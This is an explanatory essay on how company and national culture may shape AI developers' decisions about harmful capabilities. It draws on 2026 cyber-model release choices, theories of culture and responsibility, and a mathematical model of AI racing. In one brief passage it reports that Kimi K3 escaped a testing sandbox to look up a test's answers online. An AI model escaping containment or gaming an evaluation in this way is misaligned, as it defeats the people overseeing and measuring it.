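# How industry culture and national culture shape AI developers' attitudes to responsibility and harm

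## The claim about culture and what would count as evidence for it

People who build AI systems sometimes discover that a new model can do serious harm, and must then decide what to do with it. Critics of the industry, much of which is American, argue that two habits of thought skew these decisions: a reluctance to accept responsibility to society, and a tendency to divide the world into good and bad users, companies and countries. Researchers have looked for these habits with surveys, interviews, experiments and comparisons between countries. The effects of culture are hard to separate from those of money, law and competition.

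A company that finds its new model is good at breaking into computers can keep the model to itself, release it with filters, give it only to people who defend computer systems, or publish it for anyone to download. Three companies faced roughly this choice in 2026, and each chose differently.

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, acted first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for being hard to attack, for 27 years. In April Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain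 critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to the general public later the same month. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers get a model with standard safeguards, which refuses many hacking requests. Vetted security workers get fewer refusals. A small group gets GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

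Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed hacking material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, then promised to publish the model by November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the filtered model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model. The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but only by a small fraction of the large gain over the previous model.

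Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Moonshot is close behind or level, depending on the test: on one set of coding tasks, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts its model at 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra. What sets Moonshot apart is that it releases open weights. Weights are a model's numerical parameters, and anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it. Once the files have spread, the developer has little power to restrict access, watch for misuse or update the safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains. (Whether companies should publish powerful models this way became a dispute of its own in 2026.)

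Hacking skill is one example of a harmful capability, meaning something a model can do that could injure people, whether through deliberate abuse, ordinary use or the model's own actions. In August, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, drew scrutiny for actions no criminal had directed. It had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, to look up a test's answers online.

### What "culture" means

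If culture is defined loosely, it can explain anything. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) defines it more tightly, as the pattern of basic assumptions a group has developed while coping with its problems. The assumptions must have worked well enough for the group to consider them valid and therefore teach them to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

Office layouts and published charters are the surface of a culture. Beneath them are the values people cite to explain themselves, and deeper still are assumptions they no longer notice. A value becomes an assumption when acting on it solves a problem so many times that nobody thinks to question it. One sign that an outsider has raised an assumption is that insiders refuse to discuss it, or treat the outsider as ignorant or insane. Schein's examples of assumptions include the idea that businesses should be profitable.

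The claim about AI developers covers the connected cultures of the profession, the company and the nation. Schein argued that founders start with the assumptions of the culture they come from because those are the only ways of doing things they know. Experience then changes those assumptions. A young firm may set out to beat every competitor and later find it more workable to aim for a niche. An American AI company may therefore well have inherited American assumptions, but its culture can't be inferred from its location alone.

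Schein also warned against circular definitions. An observer has to identify a group independently of the culture it supposedly has. Explanations of what a group does can be circular in the same way. Saying that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it has a cautious culture explains nothing if the only evidence for that culture is that Anthropic withheld Mythos. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as whom the company hires or what it teaches new staff, preferably from before the decision.

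### Two claims that could be false

Social responsibility is the idea that a company owes duties to people beyond its owners and customers, including duties the law does not impose. Displaced responsibility means blaming a harm on someone or something other than the developer, such as the user, management or the market. Critics claim that AI practitioners (anyone who helps build AI systems in a company, including engineers, researchers, designers and managers) displace responsibility more readily than the facts warrant, and that this affects what they build and release.

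The psychologist Albert Bandura described eight ways in which people switch off their own moral objections, including displacing responsibility, spreading it across a group until no one feels it, and giving harmful acts harmless names. *AI virtues* (2020) applies his theory to people who build AI. But *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, which lists the eight mechanisms, tested Bandura's questionnaire on Chilean adolescents. If teenagers in Chile also use these mechanisms, finding them among engineers in California does not show that the industry's culture caused them. The critics need to find more moral disengagement among AI developers than among people in comparable trades.

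*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an early empirical study, reported that developers assigned the main responsibility to the user, however responsibly they themselves behaved. Tech Policy Press makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". However, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking filter all users by default, and the company vets those who want more access.

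The claim would be false if practitioners accepted as much blame as people do in other risky lines of engineering, or if blaming users in conversation made no difference to how they released their products. Someone who uses a chatbot to empty a stranger's bank account is to blame for the theft, so a developer that blames the user displaces responsibility only if it could have foreseen the harm and done something about it.

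The good-guys-bad-guys framing treats harm as the work of bad people, and the remedy as arming or favouring good people. The companies' announcements often use this framing. Anthropic wrote of capabilities that are dangerous "in the wrong hands", and added that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". OpenAI wants the same capabilities "placed in the right hands". When applied to countries, the framing overlaps with the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI dominance that one side will win.

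These phrases are weaker evidence than they seem, because computer security does involve attackers and defenders. Better evidence would be how developers discuss a harm that no malicious person caused, such as the sandbox escape. If they still talk about better users and friendlier countries, the framing is a habit, but if they talk about testing and redesign instead, they were probably just describing hacking accurately.

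A person can also accept one half of the framing without the other. One participant in the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) argued that an AI built as a mere tool, with no capacity to refuse, would let ill-intentioned people cause massive harm. This argument treats bad people as the central problem, but the remedy it suggests is to change the machine. The evidence therefore has to show both that developers worry about bad people and that this worry crowds out remedies other than helping good people.

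### How culture could change a decision

Culture could affect attitudes at a company by influencing who joins and who stays. Brown, Larasati and colleagues recount in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* that Microsoft dismissed an entire responsible AI team in spring 2023 as part of a larger round of layoffs. Former members thought their criticism of the company's speed might have been one reason. When people like that leave, fewer of the remaining staff will object to the next release. But competition could explain the dismissals equally well, since Microsoft was keen to catch up with Google at the time.

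Culture could also affect which harms people notice. Brown and colleagues cite research with 135 users and 70 developers in the United States and Australia, in which both groups cared about the quality of an AI tool but the developers cared less than the users about its social impact. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* thought of harm mainly as physical and ignored effects on society and on people's emotions. A team that does not think of something as a harm will not test for it, so the company will not weigh that harm when deciding whether to release a model.

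Culture may also affect which remedies seem natural. Schein included a group's "remedial strategies", what it does when things go wrong, among the things that the founders' home culture shapes at the start. Someone trained in computer security who learns that a model can find software flaws may first think of giving defenders a head start. Someone who came up through open-source software may think of publishing the model. Moonshot, for example, argued that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own systems, AsiaOne reported. Both remedies are defensible, but the cultural claim is that people settle on the familiar one without seriously weighing the others.

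### Rival explanations, and how to separate them from culture

Each of these decisions has other possible causes. One that varies with culture and could explain the same result is called a confound.

Profit is the obvious possible motive. A limited release to large companies is also a way to sell a model, even though withholding it sounds like a sacrifice. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and planned to charge participants after that, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

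Competition may push companies in a direction their own staff dislike. Ethics Unwrapped, a site on ethics from the University of Texas, argues that executives and staff at frontier labs openly acknowledge the dangers but speed up anyway because of rivalry. If that is right, a change in attitudes would do little. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Even Anthropic's decision to help defenders makes competitive sense. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Any firm that believed this would have a reason to help defenders early, whatever its culture.

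Law and government pressure differ from place to place. A week before Moonshot announced its filtering, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. The US government was also putting pressure on Moonshot, which it had accused in July of using banned Nvidia chips. American companies have trouble with export controls too. For example, the US government later ordered a suspension of all access to two newer Anthropic models.

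Investors react both to the dangers of AI and to the risk of falling behind. Shares in several security companies fell between 5% and 11% after Fortune (2026) revealed that Mythos existed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American investors panicked because China seemed close to catching up. Investors who fear another such surprise have reason to press developers to move faster.

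These explanations and culture predict different things when two companies face the same law and the same sort of customers and rivals. The companies should act alike if outside pressures fully determine their behavior, but still differ if company culture matters.

Anthropic and OpenAI come close to being such a pair. Both are American, they compete directly, and their models had similar hacking skills. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that in one test requiring a long chain of steps, GPT‑5.5 finished the chain in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 3 of 10, which is no real difference with so few runs. Yet one company restricted its model to a few dozen organisations, while the other, according to Neowin, took the opposite approach. This contrast is some evidence for the influence of company culture. It doesn't support an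 explanation from national culture, because shared American assumptions would have predicted the same choice from both companies.

The match is imperfect. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was in two legal disputes with the federal government at the time, and OpenAI made its choice after Mythos was publicly known. The gap between the companies also shrank. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and in October it opened a programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, which looks much more like OpenAI's scheme. Shared pressures would produce that kind of convergence. The difference between the companies in spring 2026 is probably weak evidence that something inside them mattered for a while.

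Comparing Moonshot with either American company tells us less about culture, because law, market and release method differ too. A company that publishes its weights cannot check users' identities afterwards, so it has to act before release, and removing training data is an obvious way to do that. Release method can therefore explain the filtering without any theory about Chinese culture. A fairer comparison would be with DeepSeek, which also publishes its models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1‑Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, but we can't tell from the score alone whether DeepSeek had filtered anything.

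### Attitudes, stated reasons and conduct

Even with a perfect pair of companies to compare, a researcher must still decide whether to measure attitudes, stated reasons or conduct. An attitude is what a person thinks or feels about something, such as how much a safety check is worth if it delays a launch. A stated reason is the explanation a person or company gives for a particular act, and conduct is the act itself. Sociologists have long known that the three aren't interchangeable.

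*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) defines the attitudinal fallacy as inferring what people do from what they say. Its classic example comes from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. A later study of employers found the opposite gap. Their survey answers implied a 61.7% chance of calling back a Black applicant with a criminal record, but when such applicants actually applied, employers called back 14.7% of them.

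LaPiere's proprietors behaved better than they said they would, while the employers behaved worse. So a researcher cannot apply a standard correction to what AI developers say about responsibility. Stated attitudes are still useful evidence in some cases. Jerolmack and Khan grant that attitudes predict voting quite well, and *Reassessing the Problem* (Cerulo, 2014) responds to them with suggestions for moderating their critique. Researchers need to check the link between attitudes and behaviour separately for each kind of behaviour.

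Stated reasons are also weak evidence because, as Schein observed, the values people profess are often rationalisations for what they have already done. Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos was to protect the world's software. That may be sincere, but the decision would have looked the same from outside if profit had driven it. A written promise made in advance is more useful because others can compare later conduct with it. For instance, OpenAI's safety policy committed the company, if a model reached a critical level of capability, to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, Platformer asked whether the promise now applied and got no answer, though OpenAI later announced pauses.

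Most research on AI developers measures what they say. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Of these, 106 used mainly interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. The review found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical issues over the years, but those who recognised ethical values in principle did not always prioritise them in their daily work.

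## Where the two habits of thought are said to come from

Most histories of the technology industry's outlook start in the San Francisco Bay Area of the 1960s. Other writers trace it to an economic doctrine, a law about websites or American arguments over guns. Nearly all of these accounts rely on what people in the industry have written and said, so they explain attitudes better than decisions.

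### The counterculture and the computer

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British writers Barbrook and Cameron gave the industry's outlook the name that critics still use. They describe a fusion of hippies and yuppies, two groups that had once been enemies. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters in a Berkeley park, and one man died. Less than thirty years later, heirs of both sides held much the same beliefs about computers. The hippies' heirs expected the internet to let anyone speak without fear of censorship, while the free-marketeers expected a marketplace where anyone could become an entrepreneur. Both thought the technology would bring about these changes more or less by itself, a belief known as technological determinism. Both also disliked the state, the hippies' heirs because it paid for the military and the free-marketeers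 because it regulated business.

Barbrook and Cameron trace the appeal of this mixture to the working conditions of skilled people in the industry. Programmers and designers were well paid and had a lot of freedom over their hours, but they worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of another. They could not challenge the market, and they resented anyone in authority who told them what to do. If they believed that markets and machines would deliver freedom anyway, they could accept the market and still resent authority. They could also believe that technology would solve America's social problems without any sacrifice on their part, a belief that leaves little need for social responsibility.

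Barbrook and Cameron use historical examples to expose a myth, but the examples are also good evidence against predicting a company's behaviour from this ideology. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one. The internet depended almost completely on the federal government for its first twenty years. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian executives willingly joined a state-sponsored cartel. People who drop their anti-statism when it becomes expensive are presumably acting out of financial interest.

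The essay is also a polemic, built from books and magazines rather than interviews or surveys, and Barbrook's later conversation with Schneider (2023) is titled *Polemic Becomes Canon*. In *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) call the term a buzzword for criticising Silicon Valley and ask what it means. Barbrook and Cameron thought in the original essay that many technology workers in Europe and Asia felt closer to their Californian peers than to other workers at home. If so, the culture belongs to a profession as much as to a country, and comparing countries could miss this.

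Fred Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, gives a more careful history in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He divides the counterculture into the New Left and a group he calls the New Communalists. The New Left marched and organised for political change, while the New Communalists gave up on politics and put their hopes in small-scale technology and altered consciousness, with tools that ranged from axes and hoes to LSD. Turner told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, that between 750,000 and a million Americans moved into communes from 1966 to 1973.

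Stewart Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the communes in 1968. It listed Hewlett-Packard calculators alongside deerskin jackets. After the communes failed, many of their members stayed in the Bay Area and took jobs in technology. Brand's circle later ran the WELL, an early online forum, and helped create the magazine *Wired*.

Barbrook and Cameron thought that industry had absorbed the radicals' work. Turner disagrees, at least about the New Communalists, who embraced technology and business early on. Military research laboratories had already developed the informal, entrepreneurial style of work that the New Communalists admired. In his account, this wing of the movement had turned away from politics from the start, so nobody had corrupted its politics.

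*Don't Be Evil* (2017), an interview with Turner in the magazine *Logic*, connects this to responsibility. Turner says that communes without formal rules lost any open way of negotiating who got what, and charismatic men took over. He sees the same wish for a world without politics in companies that promise to improve life by connecting people. He also points to the professional ethic of engineering, which holds that an engineer who builds something that works has done the right thing, and that other people should work out the social consequences.

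This nearly describes displaced responsibility. But engineers in Munich and Seoul also want their products to work, so the ethic may have little to do with California. Turner also suspected that some of the utopian talk is tactical, because a company that persuades Washington it is building the future can ask for lighter regulation. He thought people at Facebook sincerely wanted a more connected world but said he did not know whether their practice matched their beliefs.

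Turner also focuses on Brand and his friends, who were mostly journalists and entrepreneurs rather than people who made products. In 1995 Brand wrote in *Time* that the computer revolution was the real legacy of the sixties, a claim Turner treats as popular legend. Turner's history covers how this group taught Americans to talk about computers, so we cannot learn from it how engineers decided what to release.

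### Friedman and other people's money

The Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known argument against corporate social responsibility in *A Friedman doctrine*. He argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies, the money has to come from shareholders, from customers through higher prices or from employees through lower wages. In Friedman's view, the executive has in effect imposed a tax and decided how to spend it, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman adds that skill at running a company doesn't make an executive an expert on social problems.

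Under this argument, an AI company's long delay for safety testing would be a tax on shareholders unless the law required it or the company would eventually gain from it.

People often reduce Friedman to his headline, as Elrick and Thies point out, but the headline omits the limits he puts on pursuing profit. He rules out deception and fraud, and he accepts that executives have consciences and may refuse to work for particular companies. He also allows owners to set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, in which case the manager's duty is to that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. So even on Friedman's terms, their executives could fund safety work without misusing other people's money.

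The argument is weakest where the law is slow to respond. Friedman considered the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and replied that people who make it have failed to persuade their fellow citizens. That reply holds only if companies don't try to change the rules. A company that lobbies against a rule can't cite the rule's absence as proof that the public doesn't want it.

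It is unclear how much the essay shaped American business. Zingales writes in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later* that the dispute over whom companies should serve was already under way in the early 1930s. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of leading American executives, publicly rejected the idea that shareholders come first, although Michelle Meagher argued in the *Financial Times* that companies' actions did not match their words. Friedman expected shareholders to fire any executive who gave away their profits. If he was right, companies would put profit first whatever their managers had read, and his essay would describe an incentive rather than cause an attitude.

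### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, himself lists Friedman, Brand and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly among the "patron saints" at the end of a manifesto. A critical article in The Conversation, *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak dangerous philosophy*, traces the same line of influence, from Brand's communalism through the Californian ideology.

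In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that society has suffered a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He says its names include "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's term for preventing abuse of its products. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest flows to society, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". He also argues that AI could prevent many deaths, and he calls the deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder".

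For Andreessen, builders meet their responsibility by building, and the blame falls on whoever delays them. But an average share of the benefits doesn't show which products hurt people. The point about murder also has to apply to builders. If people who delay a useful model are responsible for deaths they could have foreseen, then so are people who release a dangerous one.

The manifesto fits the good-guys-bad-guys framing less neatly, because Andreessen divides countries into good and bad but, at least here, not people. He writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He also calls a technologically strong America "a force for good in a dangerous world" and warns, in a brief version of the race narrative, that weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

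The manifesto is also the work of an investor, Andreessen, whose firm has a financial interest in how governments regulate technology. His wealth and fame make him influential, but the manifesto isn't evidence of how many people training models agree with it.

### Section 230 and the neutral tool

American law also places responsibility on users. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a company that runs a website does not count as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libeled in a post can sue the user who wrote it, but generally not the site. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

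In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. An earlier court had found that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, was not liable. Companies were therefore safer if they ignored abuse. Congress intended Section 230 to remove that risk and protect companies that took down offensive material in good faith, not to excuse companies that ignored it. In practice, the law also protected many that left such material up.

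The idea of the neutral tool is older. In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who used its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. A company loses this defence if it promotes the abuse or builds it into the product. In 2005 the same court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster, which had encouraged illegal copying. In 2008 an appeals court distinguished "neutral tools" from the questionnaire on Roommates.com, which required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation.

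Decades of such cases could plausibly shape a culture, because the defense that "the user did it" has worked very well in court and, in Schein's account, people stop questioning what keeps working. The tool view carries over into writing about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in 2023, Andreessen describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", a description that hardly fits Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox.

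The attitude came before Section 230, though. In the 1980s the WELL greeted its members with the rule "You own your own words", which made them responsible for what they posted. In the *Logic* interview, Turner traces the companies' hands-off approach to engineering culture and adds that business rewards it. Section 230 may have rewarded it too, by lowering the legal risk.

Generative AI could help show whether developers blame users out of habit or because the law protects them. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so a company may well have no such protection for them. If developers blame users just as readily without that protection, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

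### Good guys with guns

In December 2012, a week after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association said that only "a good guy with a gun" stops a bad one. This reasoning was much older, and Phil Zimmermann had already applied it to computing. When he released the encryption program PGP in 1991, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. He warned that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy", adapting a slogan about guns.

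Dylan Dean made the comparison with AI explicit in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* in September 2023. He argues that nuclear weapons are safest in a few hands, because both sides lose in any exchange and rational owners will hold back. Guns, he says, are safest in many hands, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person, and a monopoly on guns leads to tyranny if the state holds it or plunder if criminals do. Dean thinks intelligence works like guns, so the danger is unequal access. Just as a defendant facing a trained prosecutor needs a lawyer, a person facing somebody else's AI needs an AI too. He therefore wants more open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, and opposes regulation that would leave AI to a few large companies.

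Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group, took the argument further in 2026, after open access to Anthropic's Fable model was restored following a 20-day interruption. Its *OSD 384* concedes that AI is dangerous. People usually defend software freedom as free speech, under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The group argues that as technology grows more dangerous, the Second Amendment's right to bear arms becomes the better fit, because it accepts that weapons are dangerous and still favours spreading them widely. The group cites the internet as a precedent, since governments left it largely unregulated and, the group estimates, it has been worth tens of trillions of dollars or more to consumers.

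There are serious arguments behind the slogans. Intent matters morally, which is why we judge a murderer differently from someone who kills by accident, and a person who chooses to commit a crime bears blame that the maker of the tool does not. General-purpose tools also have many uses. A bank needs to find the holes in its software in order to repair them, so a developer who removes that skill from a model takes it from the bank as well as from attackers. Finally, if a powerful technology is limited to approved users, someone has to decide who is approved. The US government has already shown that it can cut off access to a model by order, and a worse government could use that power against its critics.

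Friedman also worried about concentrated power, but he accepted that making it hard for "evil" people to do evil would make it hard for "good" people to do good. Dean would arm the good people instead. Hostility to social responsibility and faith in good guys evidently don't have to go together.

Whether spreading AI widely protects people depends on how well defence keeps up with attack, which varies by danger. A company can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in its own software, but having the same model doesn't make anyone immune to a new virus. Even Dean's lawyers need a licence, and courts can punish them. David Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, calls the good-guy argument an ideological principle rather than an evidence-based way to reduce harm. In *Balance of terror*, a version of the same essay published by Open Forum, he likens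 the case for open access to handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. As the original title shows, he objects to recklessness rather than to wide access itself.

The comparison with guns fails when a model does harm that nobody intended, because a gun does not choose a target. Open Source Defense replies that all the risks of AI are ultimately technological problems. That may be true, but it does not settle who has to solve them or whether they must do so before release.

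The gun-rights literature offers little evidence of where AI developers got their ideas. Dean and Open Source Defense show that some gun-rights supporters think about AI this way, but not that anyone at a frontier lab learned it from them. A security engineer could decide to help defenders first without having heard of LaPierre.

### Safety and acceleration in the same city

All of these accounts make the industry sound more uniform than it is. Jasmine Sun has spent much of her time among AI workers in San Francisco, and in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs. Some were libertarians, some were leftists and some had no interest in politics. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea. She says that most people she knows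 in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, and that it is not uncommon for researchers to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%.

They build it anyway, for several reasons. Sun thinks the most common is that the benefits could be enormous, including an end to disease. Others say somebody will build it regardless, so they may as well be there to make it safer. Some also want a financial stake before their labour loses its value. A smaller group, including some influential people, seems indifferent to whether humans stay in charge.

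Few of these people deny that AI could do harm. When they shift responsibility, they place it on the competition or the advance of technology more than on bad users. That sounds a lot like the determinism that Barbrook and Cameron described in 1995. It may also describe the market fairly, since the other labs probably would carry on if one researcher, or even one company, dropped out. We can't tell from Sun's interviews whether researchers believe this because of their culture or because it is true.

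Attitudes to caution also differ between parts of the industry. "Doomer", an insult for people who fear catastrophe from AI, stings most among investors and start-up founders. It stings less inside the labs, where many people share the fear and the alarm raised by pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton has given safety research some prestige. Sun adds two less flattering explanations: badly behaved models are hard to sell, and executives who care little about safety may pretend otherwise to recruit researchers who do.

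The fear of advanced AI also has roots in California. Barbrook and Cameron mocked the Extropians, a Californian group that dreamed of leaving the human body behind and becoming living machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and later co-founded a research institute that settled in Berkeley. The same small subculture produced people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to stop it, so Californian culture can't explain which position a company chooses.

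Some technology workers have also accepted responsibility even when it meant a personal sacrifice. In 2018 Google employees resigned over Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone images. Turner told Axios that resigning was "an act of courage".

Sun's evidence has limits. She spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, and she gives no counts. Talking off the record probably made people franker, but nobody else can check what they said. Sun explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that her *New York Times* essay draws on a broader base of more than 50 interviews, though these included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), she again found pessimism about ordinary workers among both doomers and accelerationists.

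She nevertheless thinks beliefs matter a great deal, because so few people can build frontier models. When DeepMind was running out of money early on, with no product or business plan, most investors thought building superintelligence was a crazy idea. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed it was possible. Anthropic, she says, declines to sell to Chinese companies although the market would reward such sales. In both cases, conviction seems to have conflicted with short-term profit, which makes them better evidence for the power of belief than any manifesto. But these were the beliefs of particular founders and investors, and they were unusual enough that most of their peers acted differently.

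## A formal model of rivalry, and the few controlled experiments

A developer that badly wants to stop a rival from winning may take more risks than one that only wants somebody to succeed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model, developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, of how such hostility could make AI less safe. Experiments could test whether real developers behave this way, but researchers have run very few on people who build AI.

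### How the race works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team rates its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It rates a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, although some teams might hate a rival enough to prefer a disaster.

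Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a mediocre team can win by taking risks.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

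s = μ/(en)

Teams take full precautions if μ is at least as large as enmity (e) times the number of teams (n). Otherwise, doubling enmity lowers safety by the same amount as doubling the number of teams.

The paper also solves two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival cuts corners. Setting μ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

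| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity makes all of these races more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that race, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

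Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because then no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But once teams know their own capability, telling them everyone else's can lower the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 56% to 42%.

Racing also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the payoff is 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither team can reach 0.5 on its own, because a team that is careful while the other is not will probably lose. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

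### An illustrative example

A simpler calculation shows how enmity can change a single decision. The numbers are invented, and the rival's behaviour is fixed. If a developer is careful, it wins half the time, and its AI is safe 95% of the time. If it rushes, it wins 90% of the time, but its AI is safe only 80% of the time. The rival's AI is also safe 80% of the time.

If the developer is careful, its own safe victories contribute 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the rival's contribute 0.5 × 0.80 × (1 − e). The two choices are therefore worth:

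- Careful: 0.475 + 0.4(1 − e)
- Rushing: 0.72 + 0.08(1 − e)

With no enmity, being careful has an expected payoff of 0.875, compared with 0.80 for rushing. With an enmity of 1, rushing is better, at 0.72 compared with 0.475. Rushing becomes the better choice once enmity exceeds about 0.23, so a developer may rush even if it thinks the rival's safe success would be only about a quarter worse than its own. Rushing raises the overall chance of disaster from 12.5% to 20%.

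But the level of enmity at which the developer starts rushing depends heavily on how much rushing improves its chance of winning. If rushing won only 60% of the time, the developer would stay careful until its enmity reached about 0.94. Two companies that felt the same about their rivals could therefore behave very differently if one had more to gain from speed.

The developer's choice also depends on how careful it thinks its rival is. Suppose rushing wins 90% of the time again, but the rival's AI is safe only half the time. Now the developer should rush even if it has no enmity, because rushing lowers the chance of disaster from 27.5% to 23%. This is a more defensible version of the good-guys-bad-guys framing, in which a developer argues that it should win because its rivals are careless. The reasoning is sound if they really are that careless, but otherwise it is a dangerous excuse.

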